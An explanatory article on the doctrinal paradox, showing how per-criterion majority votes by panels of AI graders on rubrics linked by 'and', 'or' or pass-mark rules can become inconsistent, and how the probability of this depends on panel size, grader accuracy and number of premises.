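# The doctrinal paradox in panels of AI graders: how majority votes on linked criteria become inconsistent, and how often

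## What the doctrinal paradox is

The doctrinal paradox is a contradiction that can arise when a group votes separately on logically connected questions and decides each by majority. Every member may hold consistent opinions, yet the opinions that win a majority cannot all be true. Legal scholars named the problem while studying appeal courts, where several judges decide a case by vote. It can also arise in committees, expert panels, and groups of AI models that grade written answers.

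An AI grader is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) used to judge whether an answer, written by a person or another model, meets a list of criteria called a rubric. Each criterion is a statement that the grader marks as met or not met. Since a single grader can be wrong, a developer may prefer to use a panel of several models, or several runs of one model, and combine their verdicts on the same answer. The obvious way to combine them is a per-criterion majority vote, which counts a criterion as met if more than half of the graders marked it met. An odd number of graders avoids ties.

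### A panel of three graders

Take a rubric with three criteria. P is "every claim is supported", Q is "the question is fully answered", and R is "acceptable", where an answer is acceptable if and only if it meets both P and Q. These are linked criteria, because the verdicts on some of them fix the verdict on another. P and Q are the premises, R is the conclusion, and "R if and only if P and Q" is the connection rule. Three graders read the same answer and return these verdicts:

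| | P: every claim is supported | Q: the question is fully answered | R: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Grader 2 | yes | no | no |
| Grader 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the first three rows shows one grader's verdicts, which follow the connection rule. Grader 2 rejects the answer because it is incomplete, and Grader 3 rejects it because a claim is unsupported. The bottom row shows the panel's verdicts, which break the rule by rating the answer fully supported and complete but unacceptable.

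A developer who needs a single pass or fail has two defensible ways to get one. With premise-based voting, the developer deduces R from the majority votes on P and Q, and the answer passes. With conclusion-based voting, the developer counts only the votes on R, and the answer fails.

The panel's verdicts are inconsistent even though each grader's are consistent. A grader that marked P and Q as met and R as not met would contradict itself, but that is a separate defect with separate causes. The panel must be wrong on at least one criterion, because the true verdicts obey the connection rule and the panel's do not. We can't tell from the votes alone which criterion that is, or which grader is right. If the answer is both supported and complete, Graders 2 and 3 have each made one mistake, on different premises. The majority corrects both of those mistakes, but each one also cost R a vote, so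 the panel gets R wrong. If the answer is supported but leaves part of the question open, Grader 2 was right on all three criteria, and the panel is right on R and wrong on Q.

### Why the majorities clash

Graders 1 and 2 form the majority for P, and Graders 1 and 3 form the majority for Q. A grader must be in both majorities to accept R, and only Grader 1 is. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, states that the paradox arises in a group of any size when each premise has a majority, the majorities are different, and their overlap is a minority of the whole group.

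Let *n* be the number of graders, *a* the number that accept both P and Q, *b* the number that accept only P, and *c* the number that accept only Q. Then P receives *a* + *b* votes, Q receives *a* + *c*, and R receives *a*. The paradox occurs when *a* + *b* and *a* + *c* are both more than *n*/2 while *a* is less than *n*/2. With three graders, the only solution is *a* = *b* = *c* = 1, which is the table above, apart from which grader holds which set of verdicts. Larger odd panels have more solutions. The majorities for P and Q must share at least one grader, but one is enough. Out of 101 graders, 51 could accept P and 51 could accept Q with a single grader in common, and R would then lose by 100 votes to 1.

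The paradox cannot occur when large enough majorities accept each premise. The share of graders that accept both premises is at least the share for P plus the share for Q, minus one. If 76 per cent accept each premise, at least 52 per cent accept both, and R passes. The paradox therefore occurs only when a panel is divided, but the level of agreement needed to rule it out rises with the number of premises. It is more than 75 per cent on each premise when there are two, and more than 95 per cent on each when there are ten and all are required for a pass. Below those levels the panel may still be consistent, depending on how the "no" votes are distributed among the graders.

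With a third premise, majority votes on the premises can lead a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety measure. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions. Every condition therefore passes by two votes to one, which would lead the group to buy the measure, but all three workers vote against buying it.

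Some rules linking criteria cannot produce the paradox. If a rule requires only that every answer meeting criterion A also meet criterion B, then every grader that accepts A also accepts B, so a majority for A guarantees a majority for B. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) shows that majority voting is certain to respect a rule if and only if the rule can be rewritten as a list of either-or conditions, each involving at most two criteria. "R if and only if P and Q" cannot be rewritten this way. Two of its parts, "if R then P" and "if R then Q", involve only two criteria each, and the majority row in the table obeys them. The majority row violates the remaining part, "if P and Q then R", which involves all three.

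With an "and" rule, a panel can accept both premises, P and Q, and still reject the conclusion, R. It can't accept R and reject P or Q, because any majority that accepts R also accepts P and Q.

### The same thing with "or"

Rubrics can also list faults. Suppose the developer wants to flag an answer for human review if it contains an unsupported claim or leaves part of the question unanswered. The same three graders apply this rubric with the same opinions. Grader 1 finds neither fault and does not flag the answer. Grader 2 finds that part of the question is unanswered, Grader 3 finds an unsupported claim, and both flag the answer. The panel therefore votes two to one to flag the answer, even though a two-to-one majority rejected each fault.

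Here only a minority of graders finds each fault, but a majority finds at least one and votes to flag the answer. List and Pettit point out that the "or" case is the "and" case with every statement negated. "P or Q" supports a conclusion exactly when "not P and not Q" supports its denial. A developer therefore can't avoid the paradox by rewording merits as faults. Under either wording, the vote on the conclusion is harsher on the answer than the votes on the separate criteria.

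### From appeal courts to a general theory

In *Unpacking the Court*, the American law professors Kornhauser and Sager (1986) noted that theories of adjudication dealt almost entirely with a judge sitting alone, although appeal judges nearly always sit in panels. The first case they put into a table was an "or" case. They imagined a convicted defendant who appeals on two grounds, that the police coerced his confession and that the jury was improperly selected. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. If the court votes ground by ground, both grounds fail and the conviction stands, even though two of the three judges believe the trial was defective. Kornhauser and Sager called this outcome paradoxical and thought it unfair to the defendant, but they conceded that voting ground by ground might keep the law more coherent from one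 case to the next.

In the article, Kornhauser and Sager also distinguished preference aggregation from judgment aggregation. When three children vote between the cinema and miniature golf, they are aggregating preferences. The vote is meant to reflect what they want, and no child can be mistaken. Three stewards voting on whether one jockey improperly cut off another are aggregating judgments, because the right answer doesn't depend on their votes. A grading panel also aggregates judgments. Its purpose is to find out whether the answer meets the criteria, so one can ask how often the panel is right.

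Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, traces the name "doctrinal paradox" to a 1992 article by Kornhauser, and the standard example to a 1993 article by Kornhauser and Sager. In that example, a court must hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, and three judges divide exactly as the three graders do above. Mongin adds that the paradox is not in the 1986 article. That seems too strong, because the appeal case has the full structure and lacks only the name. In the 1993 article, Kornhauser and Sager argued that neither voting on the issues nor voting on the outcome is always better.

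According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson seems in 1837 to have pointed out a problem with the same structure as the doctrinal paradox, and the Italian legal theorist Vacca noted it again in 1921. Condorcet had already shown in 1785 that majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, even when no individual voter's ranking is cyclical. Grandi places Condorcet's cycle and the court example under one definition, in which every individual respects a rule but the majority result violates it.

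The wider theory began with Pettit, who renamed the problem the "discursive dilemma". He chose "discursive" because the problem can arise in any group that tries to base its judgments on reasons, even without legal doctrine. He called it a "dilemma" because he saw it as a choice between two options, each with a drawback, rather than a strict paradox. If a group lets its members' votes settle every question, it may end up with an irrational set of views. If it insists on consistency, it may have to overrule a majority of its members on some question. List and Pettit then put the problem into formal logic and proved that it extends well beyond majority voting. Their result was the first of a series of impossibility theorems.

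### Two names, two definitions

Mongin draws a useful distinction between the doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma, though many writers treat the names as synonyms. In Kornhauser and Sager's work, the doctrinal paradox occurs when voting on the issues and deducing the outcome gives a different result from voting directly on the outcome. List and Pettit's discursive dilemma is a contradiction within the complete set of statements that the group accepts.

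List (2008), in *Judgment aggregation*, an online bibliography of the field, explains that earlier accounts held the connection rule fixed as legal doctrine, whereas later ones made it another proposition for the group to vote on. Treating premises, conclusion and rule alike made the theory much more general. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, grants the analytical advantage but calls the simplification questionable for courts, where the difference between an issue and the outcome of the case has legal meaning.

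A rubric resembles the court in this respect. The developer writes the connection rule, and the graders have no vote on it. "Acceptable" is the verdict that decides what happens to the answer, and the premises are the grounds for it. From here on, "doctrinal paradox" means that majority votes on each criterion, including the vote on the conclusion, break a fixed connection rule although every grader obeyed it. This definition combines the fixed rule from the older definition with the contradiction from the newer one.

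In such a panel, the two versions of the paradox occur in the same cases, so a figure for how often one occurs also applies to the other. Applying the rule to the majority votes on the premises gives the premise-based verdict, and the majority vote on R is the conclusion-based verdict. These two differ exactly when the panel's verdicts break the rule. If the graders also voted on the rule, they would all accept it, and the contradiction would remain.

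The three-grader table shows that the contradiction is possible, but it may still be rare. With three graders, it occurs only when one accepts both premises, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q. Graders that are nearly always right will seldom split this way. How often a realistic panel of AI graders does so depends largely on their accuracy, the probability that a grader judges one criterion correctly, and on whether their mistakes fall on the same criterion or on different ones.

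## How rubrics link criteria, and where the votes are taken

The graders' accuracy affects the paradox only if a panel votes separately on linked criteria. Whether it does depends on the grading pipeline, the software that sends each criterion to the graders, counts their verdicts and turns the counts into a result.

### From an answer to a score

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) documents one such pipeline in detail, an open-source framework for grading text with language models. One of its sample rubrics, for the task "Explain the causes and effects of the Industrial Revolution", has five weighted criteria: causes (30), effects (30), structure (12), Britain (8) and errors (−15). The weight for errors is negative because "met" on that criterion means the answer contains a mistake.

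Suppose three graders mark an essay with this rubric. The software makes a separate call to a language model for each grader and each criterion, so *N* graders and *M* criteria require *N* × *M* calls, or fifteen here. Every call contains the essay, one criterion, and an instruction to judge that criterion independently of the essay's overall quality. The model returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a short explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch separate the calls so that a good impression on one criterion doesn't affect the next. But a grader then has no access to its own verdicts on the other criteria, so nothing at this stage makes those verdicts follow a connection rule. A pipeline can instead give a grader the whole rubric in one call, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses both methods.

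Next, the software combines the three verdicts on each criterion, by default with a majority vote. A developer can instead require every grader to mark the criterion met, accept a single "met", or give some graders more weight than others. In one of the code examples, three graders have weights of 1, 1.2 and 1, which always gives the same result as a plain majority because no grader can outvote the other two. In another, two graders have weights of 2 and 1, so the grader with weight 2 decides every criterion on which they differ.

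Only then does the software calculate a score. Let *vᵢ* be 1 if the panel counts criterion *i* as met and 0 if it doesn't, let *wᵢ* be the weight of that criterion, and let *W*₊ be the sum of the positive weights. Then

score = (*v*₁*w*₁ + *v*₂*w*₂ + … + *vₘwₘ*) / *W*₊,

with anything below 0 raised to 0. If the panel finds that the essay covers causes, effects and Britain, but has a poor structure and contains an error, the score is (30 + 30 + 8 − 15) / 80, or about 0.66. By default, the software leaves a criterion that the panel could not assess out of both sums. A rubric made up only of faults starts at 1 and loses points for each fault found.

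*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same basic method, independent verdicts followed by a weighted sum, and notes that existing graders typically give all criteria equal weight. A panel adds a vote on the verdicts. Autorubric takes this vote before computing the weighted sum, and that order can determine the result.

### How criteria come to be linked

Rubric designers usually aim for independent criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) defines a rubric partly by its division into "mutually independent units". *GIM* (2026), a benchmark in which five AI graders mark every response, requires that the score on one item not depend on the others. A developer can still link the items afterwards by deciding what combination of verdicts counts as success.

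Criteria can be correlated without being logically linked. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 between five criteria over 210 attempts, but no score on one criterion logically excluded a score on another. The benchmark's decision to accept or reject an attempt is logically linked to the criteria because it depends on all five.

The simplest way to link criteria is with "and", so that work passes only if it meets all of them. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, has published a benchmark with more than 1,200 legal tasks and over 75,000 criteria. According to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), the benchmark uses this rule, and the rubric for one sample task, a memo on a company takeover, has 57 criteria. A panel of three graders would return 171 verdicts on that memo. Suppose two graders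 each mark a different criterion unmet and all the other verdicts are "met". If the panel votes on each criterion separately, every criterion has a majority and the memo passes, although two of the three graders would fail it. Almost 99 per cent of the verdicts agree with the majority, so a developer would not notice the inconsistency from the rate of agreement.

The common advice to split compound criteria in a rubric can create the same situation. The annotators for *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) had to split any criterion that joined several conditions with "and", so that each verdict would be unambiguous. When a panel grades a split criterion, it votes on each condition separately. A majority of the three graders who divided over P and Q rejects the single criterion "every claim is supported and the question is fully answered", but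 a majority accepts each half once the developer splits it.

Links with "or" arise where a rubric accepts alternatives. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can justify decisions under written rules, such as contracts and regulations. A response is complete if it passes five checks against at least one accepted justification, so the rule is an "or" between several "ands". The benchmark runs these checks with deterministic code. If a panel of AI graders voted on them instead, a majority could find the response complete even though a majority rejected each justification, just as the earlier panel flagged an answer after rejecting each fault.

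Some criteria act as gates, which determine whether later criteria apply. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) describes a system at the job site Indeed that checks AI-written text against sources such as CVs. Its first criterion is whether the text attributes any factual claims to the job seeker. If it attributes none, it automatically meets the later accuracy criteria. The rule "if there are no claims, the text is accurate" involves only two criteria, so by Grandi's theorem majority votes can't violate it, provided every grader returns a verdict on both.

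A pipeline that skips the second question removes that protection. Suppose two graders find claims but disagree about their accuracy, and the third finds no claims. If the third grader's verdict on accuracy counts as "met", the text passes by two votes to one. If the software leaves that grader out, the vote is tied. Qi and colleagues point to a related risk, that a wrong verdict at the gate turns off the checks that depend on it without any warning. To avoid this, they have the grader check for claims and verify them in the same call.

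Gates can also form a chain. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web-search tasks, gives the example of finding a paper and then its first author's email address. If the paper is wrong, there is no point in checking the address. If the pipeline records skipped steps as failed, each grader's verdicts are a run of passes followed by a run of failures. Every grader who passes the address has also passed the paper, so the panel's majority verdicts follow the same pattern and the paradox can't occur. It can occur when an answer must meet several parallel requirements, such as the properties of a piece of furniture in another of the benchmark's tasks.

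Two criteria may also mean the same thing, or one may be the other's negation. *CriterAlign* (2026) filters out such pairs, giving the example of "be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity". *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) also treats two criteria as redundant when one fully subsumes the other, but not when one is merely a prerequisite for the other, as "code compiles" is for "passes tests". Consistent graders give duplicates the same verdict, so duplicates can distort the score but don't make the majorities inconsistent. A filter for subsumption might catch a criterion such as "acceptable", which subsumes its own premises, but it would not catch a pass mark, which isn't on the list of criteria.

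### A pass mark is a connection rule

A developer links all the criteria by adding up their points and passing every answer above a certain total. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German, follows the convention of the German state examination, in which the points for the parts of the rubric add up to 100 and a solution passes with 50. The parts are the premises and the pass is the conclusion. No grader has to judge whether the solution passes, because the total determines it.

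The paradox needs only three criteria and a pass mark of two:

| | Criterion A | Criterion B | Criterion C | Criteria met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | yes | no | no | 1 | fail |
| Grader 2 | no | yes | no | 1 | fail |
| Grader 3 | yes | yes | yes | 3 | pass |
| Majority on each criterion | yes | yes | no | 2 | pass |

Two of the three graders fail this answer, yet a panel that votes on each criterion passes it. As in the first example, the majorities for A and B share only one grader.

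The clash can also go the other way. If we swap every "yes" and "no" in the graders' verdicts, the panel counts only criterion C as met and fails the answer, while Graders 1 and 2 each find two criteria met and pass it. An "and" rule is a pass mark equal to the number of criteria, and an "or" rule is a pass mark of one. Each of these rules allows a clash in only one direction. With a pass mark of two out of three, voting on criteria can be more lenient or harsher than voting on the graders' overall verdicts.

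Software can calculate each grader's result from that grader's own verdicts, as in the table. Every grader's result then follows the connection rule, but this has no effect on the paradox.

### Combining whole scores instead

*GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) takes no votes on criteria. Its benchmark has 81 practice cases in German public law, and a model must write a complete legal opinion for each. Three AI graders from different developers each receive the case, a reference solution and the model's opinion, and return a single score between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1. Each grader is told to consider correctness, completeness, structure, citations and other qualities, but decides how to weigh them. Zubaer and colleagues use the median of the three scores to limit the influence of one unusually harsh or lenient grader. For the best model, the graders' average scores differed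 by as much as 20 points out of 100.

With an odd number of graders, the median score reaches the pass mark exactly when a majority of the scores do, so taking the median gives the same pass or fail result as conclusion-based voting, whatever the pass mark. Suppose each criterion in the table above is worth a third of the score. The graders' scores are then 1/3, 1/3 and 1, and their median is 1/3. Autorubric takes the vote on each criterion first and then adds up the results, which gives 2/3. The average of the three scores is 5/9, or about 0.56, which passes if the mark is 0.5 and fails if it is 0.6.

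A panel that combines whole scores produces no verdicts on individual criteria, so it has none that could contradict each other. But the developer also can't see which criterion an answer failed. And since each grader weighs the criteria itself, the scores may not follow a common connection rule.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines what graders do when a rubric doesn't specify how to weigh its criteria. In the paper's example, one reply to a travel question names two options and mentions the cost, while the other is brief and picks one option. Under one set of weights the first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and under another it loses by the same margin, so a rubric that doesn't specify which weights to use doesn't determine a winner. Pan and colleagues then gave six models, with reasoning switched off, the verdicts on five criteria for pairs of replies, and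 told them to withhold judgment whenever each reply was better on at least one criterion. In 1,345 such conflicts, the models named a winner between 9 and 81 per cent of the time. Of these choices, 577 stayed the same when the two replies changed places, and all 577 went to the reply that was better on more criteria, although the instructions had ruled out that method.

When nobody has fixed a connection rule, a clash between a panel's overall verdict and its votes on the criteria may not be an instance of the paradox. The graders may have weighed the criteria differently, which is a disagreement about the rubric that better verdicts on the criteria would not remove.

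### Effects on the result

A contradiction is easy to see when the rubric lists the conclusion as its own criterion, like "acceptable" in the first example, but it makes the verdicts harder to use for improving the answer. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments, the software collects the failed criteria and sends them to a model, which revises the answer. If the paradox occurred there, the only failed criterion would be "acceptable", and the model would have no specific fault to correct. However, Autorubric keeps each grader's explanation, so a developer could find the two separate objections there.

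A weighted sum hides the contradiction in an ordinary-looking score. Suppose P, Q and R are each worth one point out of three. A consistent grader can only give a score of 0, 1/3 or 1, since R is met exactly when P and Q are both met. The panel in the paradox counts P and Q as met and R as unmet, which gives 2/3, a score that no consistent set of verdicts could produce.

Linked criteria can distort a summed score even when the verdicts are consistent. In the example above, an answer that fails only P loses two points, one for P and one for R. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error. An answer satisfies three overlapping criteria by making a single recommendation, and it scores higher than a more informative answer that discusses both benefits and drawbacks.

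One question in the chemistry exams that Rao and Callison-Burch used to test Autorubric has a criterion for fully explaining a certain relationship, worth about two points, and another for partially explaining it, worth about one. The highest total that any student received equals the sum of all the weights except the one for a partial explanation, which suggests that the human graders awarded one or the other but not both. The AI grader tended to award the partial point where the human grader had not. A grader that awards both gives about three points for an explanation worth about two. But if it follows the human practice, a faultless answer scores only 0.89, because Autorubric's formula divides by a total that includes both weights. If every grader awards at most one of the two criteria, a majority vote will also award at most one, because the rule involves only two criteria. This isn't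 guaranteed if graders award both.

When a rubric uses a pass mark, the paradox is not visible in the panel's verdicts. For the table above, the panel's report would show that the answer met two of the three criteria and passed, which is coherent. The developer would have to add up each grader's individual verdicts to discover that two graders had failed the answer.

### Rubrics that state their rules

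In *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluation systems commonly treat a rubric as a flat list or as part of the prompt, and leave the rules for combining criteria implicit. Their system turns the rubric into a fixed sequence of operations before grading starts. For example, it can combine the factuality and completeness scores, then cap the result if the answer is unsafe. A model judges each criterion without seeing its verdicts on the others, and ordinary code carries out the remaining operations. On four datasets, the system's scores exactly matched the reference scores more often than those of a grader that received the rubric in its prompt, by 0.62 to 6.75 percentage points.

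*Mind2Web 2* publishes its rubrics as trees. The average task has 50 nodes and the largest has 603. The grader gives a yes-or-no verdict at each end point, and code works up the tree from these verdicts to score the other nodes. Each of these nodes scores 0 if any of its critical branches scores below 1. Otherwise it scores the average of its non-critical branches, or 1 if it has none. A task counts as a success only if the top node scores 1.

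Neither system's published rules specify where a panel should vote. A developer who replaced the single grader with three could count votes at the end points, at the top, or at any level in between, and the results could differ wherever several requirements must hold together. Working down from the top doesn't seem to improve accuracy, at least for a single grader. In *From Structure to Validity* (2026), graders that worked through a tree from the top did no better than those that judged each end point separately.

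There appears to be no published count of how many rubrics contain gates, trees or all-or-nothing rules. It would also have to include pass marks, which may appear only in the scoring code or in the definition of a success rate. For instance, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a version of Harvey's benchmark with 120 tasks, each graded on a list of yes-or-no criteria. The rule linking these criteria is in the definition of the main metric, the share of tasks in which the work meets every criterion.

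## The probability of the paradox for a given panel size and accuracy

A connection rule makes the paradox possible, but whether it occurs on a particular answer depends on how the graders divide. List (2002), *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, models that division as random and calculates how often it produces a contradiction. The model and its main table go back to List (2001), a working paper with the same title, and the final version appeared in a journal as List (2005), *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*. List had courts, committees and electorates in mind, but the mathematics does not depend on who votes, so it applies equally to a panel of AI graders.

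### List's model

Under the rule "R if and only if P and Q", a consistent grader can return only four verdict sets, one for each combination of verdicts on P and Q, because those verdicts settle R. Let *p*₁₁ be the probability that a grader accepts both premises, *p*₁₀ that it accepts only P, *p*₀₁ that it accepts only Q, and *p*₀₀ that it accepts neither. List assumes that these probabilities are the same for every grader and that the graders judge independently.

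Now let *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* be the numbers of graders, out of *n*, that return these four verdict sets, in the same order. The condition for the paradox given earlier then reads

*w* + *x* > *n*/2, *w* + *y* > *n*/2 and *w* < *n*/2.

The probability of any particular set of counts is

*n*! / (*w*! *x*! *y*! *z*!) × *p*₁₁ʷ × *p*₁₀ˣ × *p*₀₁ʸ × *p*₀₀ᶻ.

The fraction is the number of ways to distribute the verdict sets among the graders, and the remaining terms give the probability of each distribution. The probability of the paradox is the sum of this expression over all counts that satisfy the three inequalities.

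The sum has few terms for small panels. *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) gives a formula for the number of possible sets of counts, which is 20 for three graders and 56 for five. Only one of the 20 is paradoxical, the three-way split in the opening example. Four of the 56 are paradoxical. In one of these, a single grader accepts both premises, two accept only P, and two accept only Q. In the other three, two graders accept both, at least one accepts only P, and at least one accepts only Q.

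With three graders, List's sum therefore has a single term:

probability of the paradox = 6 × *p*₁₁ × *p*₁₀ × *p*₀₁.

The 6 is the number of ways to assign three different verdict sets to three graders. List doesn't write out this special case, but it follows directly from his sum. The product is largest when each of the three probabilities is one third, which gives 6/27, or 22.2 per cent. A panel of three that fits List's assumptions will therefore contradict itself on at most two answers in nine, on average, however poor the graders are. A panel whose graders have different habits can exceed that limit.

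### What happens as the panel grows

List calculated the probability for eight sets of assumptions and for panels of 3 to 1,501. Five of his eight cases are enough to show the pattern. The first column gives the four probabilities and the others give the chance of the paradox, all in per cent:

| Both / only P / only Q / neither | 3 graders | 31 graders | 201 graders | 1,001 graders | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
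| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9.4 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25 |
| 26 / 25 / 25 / 24 | 9.8 | 29.5 | 37.4 | 54.3 | 100 |
| 24 / 27 / 25 / 24 | 9.7 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 0 |
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 | 13.2 | 28.4 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 | 21.6 | 91.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 |

In the first three rows, the probability of the paradox is almost the same for a panel of three, but as the panel grows it goes to 25 per cent in one row, 100 per cent in another and zero in the third. List explains this by the law of large numbers. In a small panel, the share of graders that accept a criterion can differ widely from the probability that each one accepts it. As the panel grows, the share tends towards that probability, and the majority verdict becomes predictable.

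In the second row, each grader has a 51 per cent chance of accepting P, the same chance of accepting Q, and a 26 per cent chance of accepting both. A large enough panel will therefore almost certainly accept P and Q but reject R. In the third row, the chance of accepting P is still 51 per cent but the chance of accepting Q is 49 per cent, so a large panel rejects both Q and R, which is consistent. In the fourth, more than half the graders accept both premises, and all three criteria pass. List proves that, in general, the chance of the paradox tends to 1 as the panel grows if the probabilities themselves satisfy the three inequalities for the paradox (*p*₁₁ + *p*₁₀ and *p*₁₁ + *p*₀₁ above one half, *p*₁₁ below it). If at least one of the inequalities is strictly reversed, the chance tends to 0.

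Equal probabilities fall between the two results, because P and Q then each have a probability of one half. List observed that the figures in this row appear to approach 25 per cent, which a short argument confirms. Each grader is in effect tossing one fair coin for P and another for Q. The panel therefore accepts P half the time and Q half the time, independently, so it accepts both a quarter of the time. In some of those cases a majority also accepts R, and there is no paradox, but this becomes vanishingly rare as the panel grows because each grader accepts R with a probability of only one in four. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, later settled all the borderline cases that List had left open.

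Nobody knows the four probabilities for a real panel in advance. One way to handle this is to treat every possible set of counts as equally likely, an assumption List added in the journal version. A panel of three then has a 5 per cent chance of the paradox, because one of the 20 possible sets is paradoxical. The chance rises to 4 in 56 for five graders and 10 in 120 for seven, and approaches one in eight as the panel grows. In the table, by contrast, most rows end at 0 or 100. The limit of one in eight is an average over all possible combinations of probabilities. In a growing panel, the chance of the paradox approaches 100 per cent for one eighth of these combinations and zero for nearly all the rest.

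List anticipated the objection that limits reveal little about groups with only a few members. He replied that the sum works for a group of any size, and that the limit can be a good guide to panels of a few dozen. The objection still has some force for AI graders. One of the larger panels in use is in *SLR-Eval* (2026), a software design benchmark in which three models each judge every criterion three times. That gives nine verdicts, few enough that the sum is more useful than the limit.

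### From verdict sets to accuracy

The four probabilities are hard to interpret on their own. In the second part of his paper, List derives them from the graders' accuracy. He assumes that the true verdicts on P and Q are fixed, that each grader is more often right than wrong on each premise, and that a grader's mistakes on P are independent of its mistakes on Q. List allows the accuracy to differ between premises. Alabert and Farré use a single value for both, which keeps the formulas short. The calculations below also use a single value, *c*.

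If an answer really meets both P and Q, a grader accepts both with probability *c*², only P with probability *c*(1 − *c*), and only Q with the same probability. Putting these into the three-grader formula gives a paradox probability of 6*c*⁴(1 − *c*)². List published only the limits for this case, so the percentages from here on are new calculations based on his assumptions.

For graders that guess, with *c* = 0.5, the formula gives 9.4 per cent, the same as the first row of the table. The probability rises to a maximum of 13.2 per cent when the graders are right two times in three, then falls to 9.8 per cent at an accuracy of 0.8, 3.9 per cent at 0.9, and 1.2 per cent at 0.95. A modest improvement in poor graders can therefore make the paradox more frequent. Among good graders, halving the error rate cuts the probability to roughly a quarter, because two graders have to make a mistake on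 the same answer for the paradox to occur.

List stresses that the probability of the paradox depends heavily on whether a grader's mistakes on P and Q are independent. If each grader were right about Q exactly when it was right about P, the paradox could not occur. Every grader would be right on both premises or wrong on both, so the same majority would decide all three criteria.

### A formula for any number of premises

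A rubric with an all-or-nothing rule usually has more than two premises. In *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. The rubrics have between 5 and 13 criteria, with a median of 7.5. *ShellBench* uses a single AI grader, but a panel applying the same rubrics would have a connection rule with one premise per criterion.

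Suppose a pass requires all *k* premises and the answer meets every one of them. Let M*ₙ*(*q*) be the probability that more than half of *n* graders say yes when each independently says yes with probability *q*. For three graders, M₃(*q*) = 3*q*² − 2*q*³. The probability of the paradox then follows in three steps.

A majority of the panel accepts each premise with probability M*ₙ*(*c*). Mistakes on different premises are independent, so the panel accepts all *k* premises with probability M*ₙ*(*c*)*ᵏ*.

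A grader accepts the conclusion only if it accepts every premise, which it does with probability *cᵏ*. A majority therefore accepts the conclusion with probability M*ₙ*(*cᵏ*).

Finally, any majority that accepts the conclusion also accepts every premise. The cases in which the conclusion wins are thus a subset of the cases in which all the premises win, and the paradox accounts for the remainder:

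probability of the paradox = M*ₙ*(*c*)*ᵏ* − M*ₙ*(*cᵏ*).

With two premises, three graders and an accuracy of 0.8, each premise wins a majority 89.6 per cent of the time, so both win 80.3 per cent of the time. Each grader accepts the conclusion with probability 0.64, so the conclusion wins a majority 70.5 per cent of the time. The difference is 9.8 percentage points, as before.

With nine graders of the same accuracy, both premises win a majority 96.1 per cent of the time but the conclusion does so only 81.1 per cent of the time, and the paradox rises to 15.0 per cent. The larger panel is better on every criterion but more often inconsistent, because the votes on the premises improve faster than the vote on the conclusion. The probability of the paradox peaks at 15.1 per cent with seven graders, falls to 9.1 per cent with 21 and 2.0 per cent with 51, and approaches zero as the panel grows.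 Over the panel sizes developers are likely to use, though, adding graders of this quality makes the paradox more common.

### Longer rubrics and the accuracy threshold

The number of premises has a much larger effect than the number of graders. The next table shows the chance of the paradox, in per cent, for graders with an accuracy of 0.9 and an answer that meets every premise:

| Premises | 3 graders | 9 graders | 51 graders | Limit | Accuracy threshold |
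|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.707 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 28.2 | 9.5 | 0 | 0.871 |
| 10 | 47.3 | 82.2 | 98.7 | 100 | 0.933 |

The last column comes from List's result for *k* premises. In a large panel, every premise is sure to win its vote as long as *c* is above one half. The conclusion wins only if a single grader is more likely than not to accept it, which requires *cᵏ* to be above one half. The threshold is therefore

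*c* = 0.5^(1/*k*).

As the panel grows, the probability of the paradox approaches 100 per cent if the graders' accuracy is better than chance but below this value, and zero if it is above. Exactly at the threshold, the majority in a very large panel accepts the premises almost every time but the conclusion half the time, so the probability approaches 50 per cent.

An accuracy of 0.9 is far above the threshold for two premises, slightly above it for five, and below it for ten, so enlarging the panel has a different effect in each case, as the table shows. With two premises, adding graders makes the paradox less likely from the start. With ten, it makes the paradox steadily more likely. With five, the paradox is more likely with nine graders than with three, and the benefit predicted by the limit appears only with panels much larger than anyone is likely to run.

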